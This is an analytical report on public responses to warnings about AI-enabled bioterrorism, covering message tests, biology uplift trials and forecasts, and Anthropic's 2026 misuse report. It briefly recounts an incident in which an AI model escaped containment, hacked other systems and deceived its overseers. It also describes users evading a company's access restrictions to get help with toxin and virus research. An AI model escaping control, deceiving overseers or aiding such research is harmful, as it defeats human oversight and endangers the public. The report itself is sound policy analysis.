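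The effect of fatigue is harder to measure. In the same survey, 38 per cent said they were mentally and emotionally exhausted by the constant cycle of COVID-19 health warnings and changes to daily life. The question combines tiredness of warnings with tiredness of restrictions, and the figure does not show that exhaustion made anyone ignore bird flu. Evidence of that would be exhausted people being less worried, or less willing to act, than others of the same age and party. Concern about bird flu has also faded without COVID-19 fatigue. Years before the pandemic, the share of Americans concerned about it fell from 35 to 27 per cent in a year, according to an Associated Press–Ipsos poll reported by CIDRAP.

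In January 2025, Ipsos asked people what they would do in a widespread outbreak. Only 8 per cent said they would take none of the listed precautions, while 71 per cent said they would wash their hands more, 43 per cent would avoid large indoor gatherings and 41 per cent would wear a mask in crowds. These answers suggest that fatigue has not made most people unwilling to respond. But only 36 per cent said they would probably or definitely get a bird flu vaccine, and in 2003 far fewer health workers took the smallpox vaccine than had said they would.

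The low personal risk may still have weakened support for preventing a pandemic. In *Public Risk Perceptions and Policy Attitudes Toward Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza*, Motta, Lunz Trujillo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 831 adults and found less support for policies to limit the spread of H5N1 among people who were less worried, Republicans, and people hostile to intellectuals. Motta and colleagues fear that politicians will not act without stronger signals from voters. The finding is a correlation, and people who dislike regulation may play down the risk for that reason. It is still a concern for people who warn about AI-enabled bioterrorism, since most of their listeners will also see little danger to themselves.

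The public may find it easier to support rules that mainly burden producers, as AI safety rules would. Cortland and Adcox, writing for the progressive polling group Data for Progress in 2024, reported that a bipartisan majority of voters backed a federal ban on raw milk products. The size of that majority is uncertain because a pollster with a political purpose can word a question to help its cause. But support from both parties would be surprising if the warnings had turned the public against action on bird flu.

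## Tests of AI-risk messages on the American public

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to read an AI warning about a pandemic and then compared their reactions by how they felt about COVID-19 or the CDC. But researchers and campaigners have tested many other AI messages on Americans since 2022. Those tests give some idea of which dangers people find persuasive, whether catastrophic warnings backfire, and when people suspect exaggeration.

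### Jobs and children ahead of weapons and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025 to find which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the danger that AI destroys humanity).

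Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling, so everyone saw each message about three times. A message scored above zero if people chose it as most compelling more often than as least compelling. Because people had to choose, they could not rate every message highly, as they tend to do.

Messages about jobs scored best, and those about children also did very well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract calls it the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

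Messages about weapons of mass destruction fell in between, with engagement that Trippenbach and colleagues call modest. They appealed mainly to the oldest people and to those who had voted for Donald Trump. This is the closest any of the tests came to scoring an AI-biology warning separately, and the result does not fit the idea that conservatives angry about COVID-19 would be the first to reject one. But the paper discusses weapons as a single theme, so reactions to nuclear threats may explain the score. A Trump voter could respond well to the word "weapon", which suggests national security, but badly to "pandemic", which suggests the CDC.

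Every question in this kind of test must produce a winner and a loser, so a message that persuaded everybody would still score badly if the others persuaded them more. The test had no control group that read no message, so it could not detect a backfire. Each theme also had only three messages, a small sample of what could be written about it. One odd message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero.

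Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weakness of extinction messages to people's tendencies to avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and attend most to things they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that no experiment has shown that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI messages. They also discuss an apparent exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. The film did affect public opinion, and they argue that this was because many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

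By that argument, an engineered pandemic should be the easiest AI catastrophe to explain, because nearly every adult remembers 2020. Hendrycks likewise thinks COVID-19 made such warnings more persuasive. But people also tend to avoid reminders of death, which could make the warnings less persuasive, and the test cannot show which effect matters more.

### Do catastrophic warnings backfire or crowd out other worries?

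Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested critics' frequent complaint that existential-risk warnings distract the public from harms AI is already doing. Their three experiments, run in 2024, included 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American and the rest British. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A fourth group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines differed in content but not in tone.

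Headlines about existential risk from AI raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. These are small effects, equal to 6 or 7 per cent of the scale's range. People still thought AI's immediate harms were more likely.

The evidence that existential warnings distract people from immediate harms was weak. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines thought the immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and with that many, three or four would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a difference of 0.11 in the opposite direction, which could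 easily be chance.

These experiments are the closest anyone has come to testing whether an AI-biology warning would make people discount other AI warnings. A dramatic warning about AI did not make people care less about its other harms. But participants rated those harms immediately afterwards, and did not hear a second warning from someone they might have stopped believing. The experiments also treated the five headlines as a set, so they give no separate result for biology, and the article does not break the results down by party or by trust in health agencies.

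A smaller study found a stronger reaction to longer texts. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions of it, and found little or no effect. To check that reading could shift opinions at all, they also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI.

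These readers came away with a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The loss of confidence in testing is awkward for campaigners, because compulsory safety tests are among their most common demands. A frightening text may be less effective if it leaves readers doubting the remedy. The finding about testing is tentative, since Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading, which could explain part of the change.

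Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026, in which Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the danger and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Warning fatigue could produce this response in people who have heard the arguments many times, but the experts may simply have had less to learn. The audience had also chosen to attend, and 93 per cent already agreed with a statement about extinction risk from AI that compared it with pandemics, so the survey provides almost no evidence about sceptics.

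Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the reasons Americans gave for rejecting the statement. About 23 per cent did not accept that AI would cause extinction, and about 9 per cent thought people would keep it under control. Many said that other threats were more imminent. Some of these may have rejected the comparison between AI and pandemics because they take pandemics more seriously, which would not suggest that they are tired of pandemic warnings.

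Wilson, who wants a mass movement for safe AI, reports a pilot study in which people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because people asked whether a warning they just read changed their minds can guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

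None of these results looks like a backfire. They concern average readers, however, and could hide a backfire in a small distrustful group.

### When a warning sounds like fearmongering

Focus groups give a better idea of why people disbelieve a warning. The research firm Engagious held two rounds of them, in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people continuously rate what they are hearing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that worked with all four groups by the second round. It went through four stages:

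1. Current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem, the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and behaved deceptively.
3. Future problems, including people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or to gain control over others, and AI itself becoming a threat.
4. Specific government measures, such as federal testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch".

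An AI-biology warning would belong in the third stage, under catastrophic harm caused by people using AI. Engagious gives no separate result for one.

The first-round script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and Engagious reports that they no longer saw the future dangers as "implausible cases of fearmongering".

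This suggests that whether people call a warning fearmongering depends on who gives it and what proof they offer. That is a problem for warnings about AI and biology, because they often come from the same executives and no attack has happened that could serve as proof, as the Hugging Face incident did. A campaigner could cite a real hacking case to make the threat of an engineered virus more believable, but nobody has tested whether this works.

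The incident may not fully explain the improvement, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the argument that AI makes people stupider with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an open admission that the risks sound like Hollywood. Its summary gives neither the number of participants nor their scores, so readers have to trust its judgement about what worked.

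Distrust of AI companies also appears in larger surveys. The Seismic Foundation, a campaign group where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. It found that 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, asked American voters about a series of statements. One of the two with the highest net agreement was that AI was working to install "a rich and powerful elite". People who believe this may well agree that AI is dangerous but still not accept a warning about it from Altman.

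The focus groups also give some reason to doubt that campaigners need to warn of catastrophe. In the first round, participants supported the six policies Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they mistrusted bureaucracy.

### Polls that mention bioweapons

Many poll questions about AI policy mention bioweapons, usually in a list with other dangers. *AI Toplines* (AIPI, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. One question asked voters to choose between no regulation of AI systems and guardrails that would, among other things, stop people using AI to create bioweapons. Guardrails won by 78 per cent to 8, with 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans in favour. Such a large majority is not very surprising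 when the alternative was no regulation at all.

Two other questions come closer to a comparison of wordings. Both asked whether the government should review advanced models before release or mostly leave companies alone, but only one named specific threats.

| Who preferred a safety review | Question naming cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks | Question comparing AI with new drugs |
|---|---|---|
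| All voters | 69% | 68% |
| Democrats | 74% | 76% |
| Republicans | 62% | 64% |

All of these gaps are well within the margin of error. If mentioning bioweapons had put many people off, support should have been lower in the first column, or higher if the mention had been especially persuasive. But the questions differed in other ways, and the same people answered both. An earlier question had also mentioned bioweapons, so everyone had just read the word when they reached the drug question. A proper test would give each wording to a separate random group.

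AIPI also did not ask voters about COVID-19 or the CDC. The results make it unlikely that most Republicans react badly to the word "bioweapons", but they don't show how the minority who are angriest about the pandemic would respond to a longer account of an engineered virus.

### The public expects AI to prevent pandemics

The Seismic Foundation survey published as *On the Razor's Edge* also asked where people expected AI to do good or harm over the next five years. Of the areas listed, they expected the most benefit in biosecurity and pandemic prevention. Richer people, who might be more likely to have come across warnings about AI and biology, were even more optimistic.

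One suggested explanation is that the phrase covers two different things. Specialists who read "biosecurity" think of stopping someone from making a weapon, while most people probably think of the next COVID-19 and imagine AI helping scientists find vaccines and treatments faster. Respondents expected a similar improvement in healthcare, which fits this explanation. But nobody asked them what they had in mind, and the result combines five countries, so American opinion may differ. A survey could test this by asking separately about AI's effect on natural outbreaks and on deliberate attacks.

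If the explanation is right, the public has hardly noticed warnings about AI and biology, so it can't be tired of them. The same people rated biosecurity and pandemic prevention as the second least serious problem today, above only AI. A warning about AI and biology therefore combines two subjects that most people do not consider urgent, and contradicts their expectation that AI will help with biosecurity. The contradiction may surprise them into paying attention, or it may lead them to dismiss the warning.

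### Why these tests cannot show fatigue

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is one of the largest research projects but the least relevant. It involved 8,255 people, of whom 7,867 took part in three survey experiments. Its messages were about bias, for example comparing AI to an amplifier that turns up the prejudices in its data. Despite the publication date, the experiments ended in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, so they measured opinion before most of the public argument about AI catastrophe. A test of AI-biology warnings should copy the project's use of a comparison group that read no message.

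The other tests compare as follows.

| Test | Did it score a pandemic or bioweapon warning separately? | Groups it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Only weapons of mass destruction as a theme | Age, sex, 2024 vote and others |
| Hoes and Gilardi | No, five existential-risk headlines together | None in the article |
| Hou and colleagues | No, excerpts from three articles together | None by politics |
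| Kestin and Soares | No, one statement that mentions pandemics | Familiarity with the subject |
| Engagious | No, one script with many dangers | Ideology and sex |
| AIPI | No, bioweapons in a list of threats | Party |

None of these tests reports results by trust in health agencies or by attitudes to COVID-19. Party affiliation is a poor substitute, because by 2026 both parties contained many people who distrusted the CDC, for different reasons.

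The tests also recorded what people said, which can differ greatly from what they do, as the smallpox campaign of 2003 showed. Hoes and Gilardi gave people a petition to sign, which is closer to real behaviour, but their article reports only the ratings of risk. Focus groups of a few dozen people are also too small to represent the country, and one confident speaker can sway the rest.

Fatigue is even harder to detect, because tired people mostly stop listening, while participants in these studies were paid to read. Hoes and Gilardi recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Hou and colleagues used the same site, paid each person $16.50 and excluded anyone who failed a reading test. These experiments can show whether a warning persuades people who read it carefully, but not how many would read it at home.

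Each experiment also lasted only one session, too short to show warning fatigue, which builds up over many. The longest record here is a chart of Google searches that Trippenbach and colleagues compiled for August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement appeared in May 2023, but even then they were very low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot drove them up. Public interest in extinction warnings seems to have been slight from the start, rather than to have worn out.

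An experiment to test whether pandemic warnings work less well on people exhausted by them is affordable, but it has to be large. Suppose that 38 per cent of Americans are exhausted by pandemic warnings, the share who said something similar in the 2024 bird flu survey. Suppose also that about half of people support safety tests for AI, and that a pandemic warning raises support by ten points less among exhausted people than among everyone else. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap, researchers would need about 1,700 people in each group, or roughly 5,000 across three groups shown a pandemic warning, a different AI warning or no warning. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than twice that total. Detecting a gap of five points would take about 20,000 people.

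The researchers would have to ask about fatigue and trust in the CDC before showing the warning, since reading it could change the answers.

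## Warnings about AI and biological weapons from 2023 to August 2026, and the evidence behind them

Judging whether any of the warnings about AI and bioweapons since 2023 have come true requires knowing what each speaker predicted, which was often more cautious than the news coverage. It also requires studies of uplift, the help that AI adds beyond what existing tools such as the internet provide.

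### The 2023 testimony

Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI models could help someone misuse biology (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). He said models at the time could supply some of the specialist knowledge missing from textbooks and Google, but only "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a "substantial risk" that, if progress continued without suitable guardrails, models would supply all of it within two to three years.

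Amodei was predicting what AI models would be able to do between July 2025 and July 2026, not whether anyone would carry out an attack. Some reports made this sound more urgent. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* described his fear that AI could help create bioweapons "in as little as two years", without mentioning the guardrails. Someone who read only that sentence could have concluded in July 2025 that he was wrong, a year before his forecast period ended.

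Officials soon gave similar warnings, and in November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, thought there was too little evidence that a chatbot would help a terrorist more than a search engine would. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet weapons programmes, told Matsakis that each stage of the work needs different experts and that AI cannot replace their hands-on experience. Anthropic had hired Rocco Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, to test its chatbot Claude for more than 150 hours. Casagrande was more worried, having found AI models much better at science than he had expected.

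### The first uplift trials

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the early trials. In one from 2023, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that AI would put pandemic viruses within reach of untrained people. But every group had AI, so the trial could not show whether the students would have done as well with the internet alone.

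In a study published in 2024, RAND, an American policy research organisation, randomly assigned 45 people to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. The plans made with AI did not score significantly higher. OpenAI also found no significant benefit from AI among 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 students. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but did not make clear whether the difference could be due to chance.

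Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biology. Several of them worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI companies that would have to follow any new safety rules, but their account of the trials is fair. Trials this small could have missed a modest benefit from using a chatbot, and their results soon went out of date. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a 2025 meeting where one expert pointed out that the studies guiding policy that year had appeared in 2024 and tested models built in 2022. The early trials are therefore some evidence that the chatbots of the time added little, but weak evidence against a forecast about 2025 or 2026.

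### Higher risk levels in 2025

In spring 2025 the non-profit SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what to do when laboratory work goes wrong. Virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1 per cent of questions in their own specialities. According to Transformer, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of the virologists.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which make a model harder to misuse or steal, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic called them a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that someone could try to make "something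 like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible".

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its coming models to reach the "high" level on its internal risk scale. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* quotes the description of that level as "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training". According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected some successors of o3 to reach that level, but OpenAI gave no date.

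Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the company's uplift trials. People had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon, using the internet either alone or with a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to the plans written with Claude Opus 4, which also contained fewer critical errors. Anthropic attributed the difference from RAND's result to improvements in models since 2023. In a 2024 laboratory pilot with only eight people, it had found no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, with or without AI, so Anthropic suspected that a lack of hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than sceptics believed.

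Outsiders cannot check much of this. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) noted that Anthropic had set its threshold for significant extra risk at five times the score of the internet-only group. That group scored 25 per cent, which put the threshold at 125 per cent, and Anthropic had not said whether a score could exceed 100. Ho and Berg also argued that a low score on a biology test is reassuring but a high score is hard to interpret, because no written test captures the difficulties of real laboratory work. They concluded that companies had no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but they thought Anthropic's precaution "largely justified" because nobody could rule the danger out.

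### The 2026 essay and the laboratory trial

On 26 January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, went further than he had in 2023. He wrote that models might already know enough to guide someone through a biological attack from start to finish, and that by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 they were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He did not expect an attack as soon as one became possible, but over a few years, with millions of people using such models, he saw "a serious risk of a major attack" that could kill millions. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called the essay a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings.

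Amodei's argument was mainly about motive. He said that the people who could make such a weapon today are mostly highly trained scientists with a lot to lose, who rarely want to kill strangers, and that AI could give the same ability to people who do. He thought the best objection was that those people might still not choose biology, because it is slow, hard to aim and may infect the attacker. He replied that motives change, that terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have prepared for a long time, and that an attack has to happen only once.

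The disagreement is about how likely a person able to carry out a biological attack is to do so, which nobody knows. Suppose AI gives a million people that ability, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is about 63 per cent. If each person's chance is one in 100 million, it is about 1 per cent. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This suggests that few highly trained people want to carry one out, but Amodei fears attacks by people without that training.

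*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., February 2026) reported the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation whose staff include a co-author of the paper, says the trial tested whether AI's high scores on biology tests meant that it could help novices do laboratory work.

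In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks to attempt five safe tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). But people with AI tended to get further, and on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of them succeeded. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

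So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a true doubling of the completion rate. The pooled estimate is hard to reconcile with the tripling Amodei mentioned, but not with the doubling. The comparison is loose, though, because the trials Anthropic had described in most detail tested written plans.

AI helps beginners much more when they work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 beginners on computer-based tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they did better than experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Experts seem to benefit too. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on their plans, compared with 0.37 for those without it, though even the best plan was not fully workable.

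Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled people, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about novices. Researchers do not yet appear to have published a laboratory trial measuring how much AI helps skilled people. The trial of 153 novices therefore provides little evidence about them.

### Reassurance in May, an appeal in June

Around the start of May 2026, The New York Times published transcripts in which chatbots discussed biological attacks. David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford University, had tested one of the chatbots for an AI company before its release. Wilkins reports in *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* that Relman found it chilling when the chatbot answered questions he had not thought to ask, and that he considered the company's fixes insufficient. He refused to name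 the company or the pathogen.

Anthropic and OpenAI played down the transcripts. Alex Sanderford, Anthropic's head of trust and safety policy, said that "plausible-sounding text" was very different from what someone would need to carry out an attack. An OpenAI spokesperson said that this kind of expert testing did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm.

These statements can be consistent with the companies' warnings. Anthropic had already called its written trials "imperfect proxies" for the real world, and a model can give alarming answers without being useful in practice. But Anthropic had also cited higher scores on written plans as a warning sign, and four months earlier its chief executive had suggested that models might already know enough for the whole process. Someone who already distrusted AI companies could conclude that the companies call the danger serious in their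 own essays and slight when a newspaper finds fault with their products. No survey seems to have measured how many people drew that conclusion.

On 4 June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and former security officials in a letter asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers and keep records. The full text, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), is much more cautious than Amodei's essay. The signatories called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. They saw "a real possibility" that lack of knowledge would hold attackers back less than it has so far, but gave no date.

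Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the letter in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, under a headline claiming that AI was "making it too easy to design and create bioweapons". The signatories had not claimed that.

The signatories included Relman, Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, and executives of companies that make synthetic DNA. Richard Ebright, a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, also signed, and he might be more credible than a health official to people still angry about COVID-19. The letter backed a specific measure, which conservatives in the 2026 focus groups preferred to "more regulation" in general. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill to require screening. Researchers have not tested whether the letter persuaded anyone beyond its signatories.

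In August, a RAND report proposed nine ways to prevent an AI-enabled attack. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). In the same week, Anthropic warned that without strong safeguards, its models' research abilities could help people develop bioweapons.

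### The critics and the replies

Mauroni, who writes about defence against weapons of mass destruction, accepts that an AI model without safeguards could help someone handle and grow a dangerous organism. He objects that the warnings usually leave out how an attacker would get the right strain and spread it. He adds that the warnings rarely name a country or group that wants to do this, and that an angry loner can buy a gun more easily. He would rather the government spent its money on pandemics, which he considers far more likely.

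Mauroni's point about the difficulty of obtaining the organism is a good reason to control the supply of materials, as the June letter proposed. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers fulfilled an order containing genetic material from the 1918 flu virus, so this obstacle may be smaller than Mauroni thinks. But nearly all the published tests leave out dispersal and other practical difficulties, so his objection about them stands.

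In June 2026, an anonymous biologist directly accused Anthropic of fearmongering in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest essay published by Cremieux. The biologist complained that outsiders cannot inspect the tests behind Anthropic's warnings, and that the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 blocked even simple questions about biology. The biologist also judged the company's competence by BioMysteryBench, a biology test it had published, and found apparent errors. For example, one question asked which human organ some data came from, although the genes were from a mouse.

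The complaint about secrecy is fair, and Ho and Berg had raised it a year earlier. The errors in BioMysteryBench are weaker evidence, because the benchmark measures how well models analyse biological data, not whether they are dangerous. The biologist also checked it quickly and admitted that some of the criticisms might be mistaken. Mechanize, which sponsored the essay, builds training environments for AI companies, and the essay relies on arguments by Mechanize's founders that technology advances gradually.

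Ho and Berg note that companies may have a reason to understate biological risk, since a higher rating brings extra safeguards and delays. Amodei writes that the filters against bioweapon requests make up nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. A company that only wanted to advertise its models' power would have little reason to pay for these filters, although it could still sincerely overestimate the danger.

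### Which warnings could be proved wrong

No AI-assisted biological attack was publicly known by the end of August 2026, shortly before Anthropic released its September report on biological misuse. That alone does not refute any of the warnings, because none of them predicted an attack by then.

| Warning | Deadline | What would count against it | Position at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
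| Amodei, July 2023: without guardrails, AI may supply all the missing knowledge | July 2025 to July 2026 | Models without safeguards add little | Doubtful for 2025, untested for 2026 |
| Anthropic, May 2025: it cannot rule out that its model would help novices | None | Strong evidence of no uplift | Not refuted |
| OpenAI, June 2025: some successors of o3 will reach "high" | None | Later models stay well below that level | Close or correct, by OpenAI's own judgement |
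| Amodei, January 2026: serious risk of a major attack | "A few years" | Many years without an attack, despite capable and widely available models | Too early to judge |
| Letter to Congress, June 2026: lack of knowledge may stop holding attackers back | None | Almost nothing | Not refuted |

Amodei's 2023 forecast is the only one with a clear date. It assumed that companies would not add guardrails, and they have since added them to their public products. But the trial of 153 novices, held exactly two years after he spoke, came close to testing what would have happened without guardrails, because the models' safety filters were switched off. AI did not help the novices complete the core tasks, which counts against the earlier end of his range. However, he was talking mainly about knowledge, and by early 2026 beginners with AI were outscoring experts on several written tests. He seems to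 have been roughly right about the knowledge models would provide, and too early, if not wrong, about how much it would help an untrained person.

OpenAI's forecast is harder to judge because the company itself decides whether a model has reached the level. In December 2025 it described its model GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm.

Amodei's 2026 warning is even harder to check because, like the swine flu memorandum of 1976, it gave no probability. If nothing happens by 2029, someone who took "serious risk" to mean a 50 per cent chance within three years will probably think him discredited, while someone who took it to mean 5 per cent will hardly change their mind.

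Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would give an answer much sooner than waiting for an attack. However, an AI system that makes beginners much better at laboratory work does not make an attack more likely by the same factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

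## Anthropic's September 2026 report on biological misuse and how it was received

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of scientists using its Claude models for research that could help someone develop biological weapons. Earlier warnings about AI and biology had relied mainly on tests and forecasts. Anthropic believed that no company had published evidence like this before.

### The five cases

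Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and software for conventional weapons. The people in the biology cases were working scientists who had evaded Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries. The company withheld their names, institutions and countries.

| Subject of the research | What worried Anthropic | What Claude did |
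|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Plans to make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity, at a military research institute | Safety filters blocked the grant application, but Claude later edited related research documents |
| Bird flu | Plans to adapt the virus to mammals, by a group that probably had samples of it | Helped with data analysis and study design |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Work with live viruses at a state-linked laboratory | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
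| Animal venoms | State support, and a method that could yield paralysing toxins as well as painkillers | Helped build a catalogue of venoms and software to design new ones |
| Toxins | State support, and a request to keep progress reports vague | Helped with the computer-based redesign and co-wrote the reports |

Anthropic could not tell whether any of this was meant for weapons. "We do not assert that they intended harm," it wrote of the scientists. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that he did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for weapons, but that a military institution doing gain-of-function research was concerning (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

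Someone developing a vaccine and someone developing a weapon may need the same knowledge. Anthropic pointed to Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive. On this view, a scientist could honestly deny working on weapons and still be contributing to them. Anthropic also argued that sophisticated weapons developers make their requests look harmless, while openly malicious requests often come from amateurs. That may be true, but it makes suspicion hard to disprove, because a harmless-looking request could come from either an innocent researcher or a skilled deceiver.

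For its report, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only "some" had notable potential for misuse. If "most" means more than half, at most about 17 could have been of concern, and the true number may be much smaller. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the company did not give that number.

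Anthropic also described Claude's contribution as limited. Its filters had restricted the bird flu researcher to older, weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help. None of the biology cases involved its most capable models, and the company wrote that the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats "currently uplifted by Claude".

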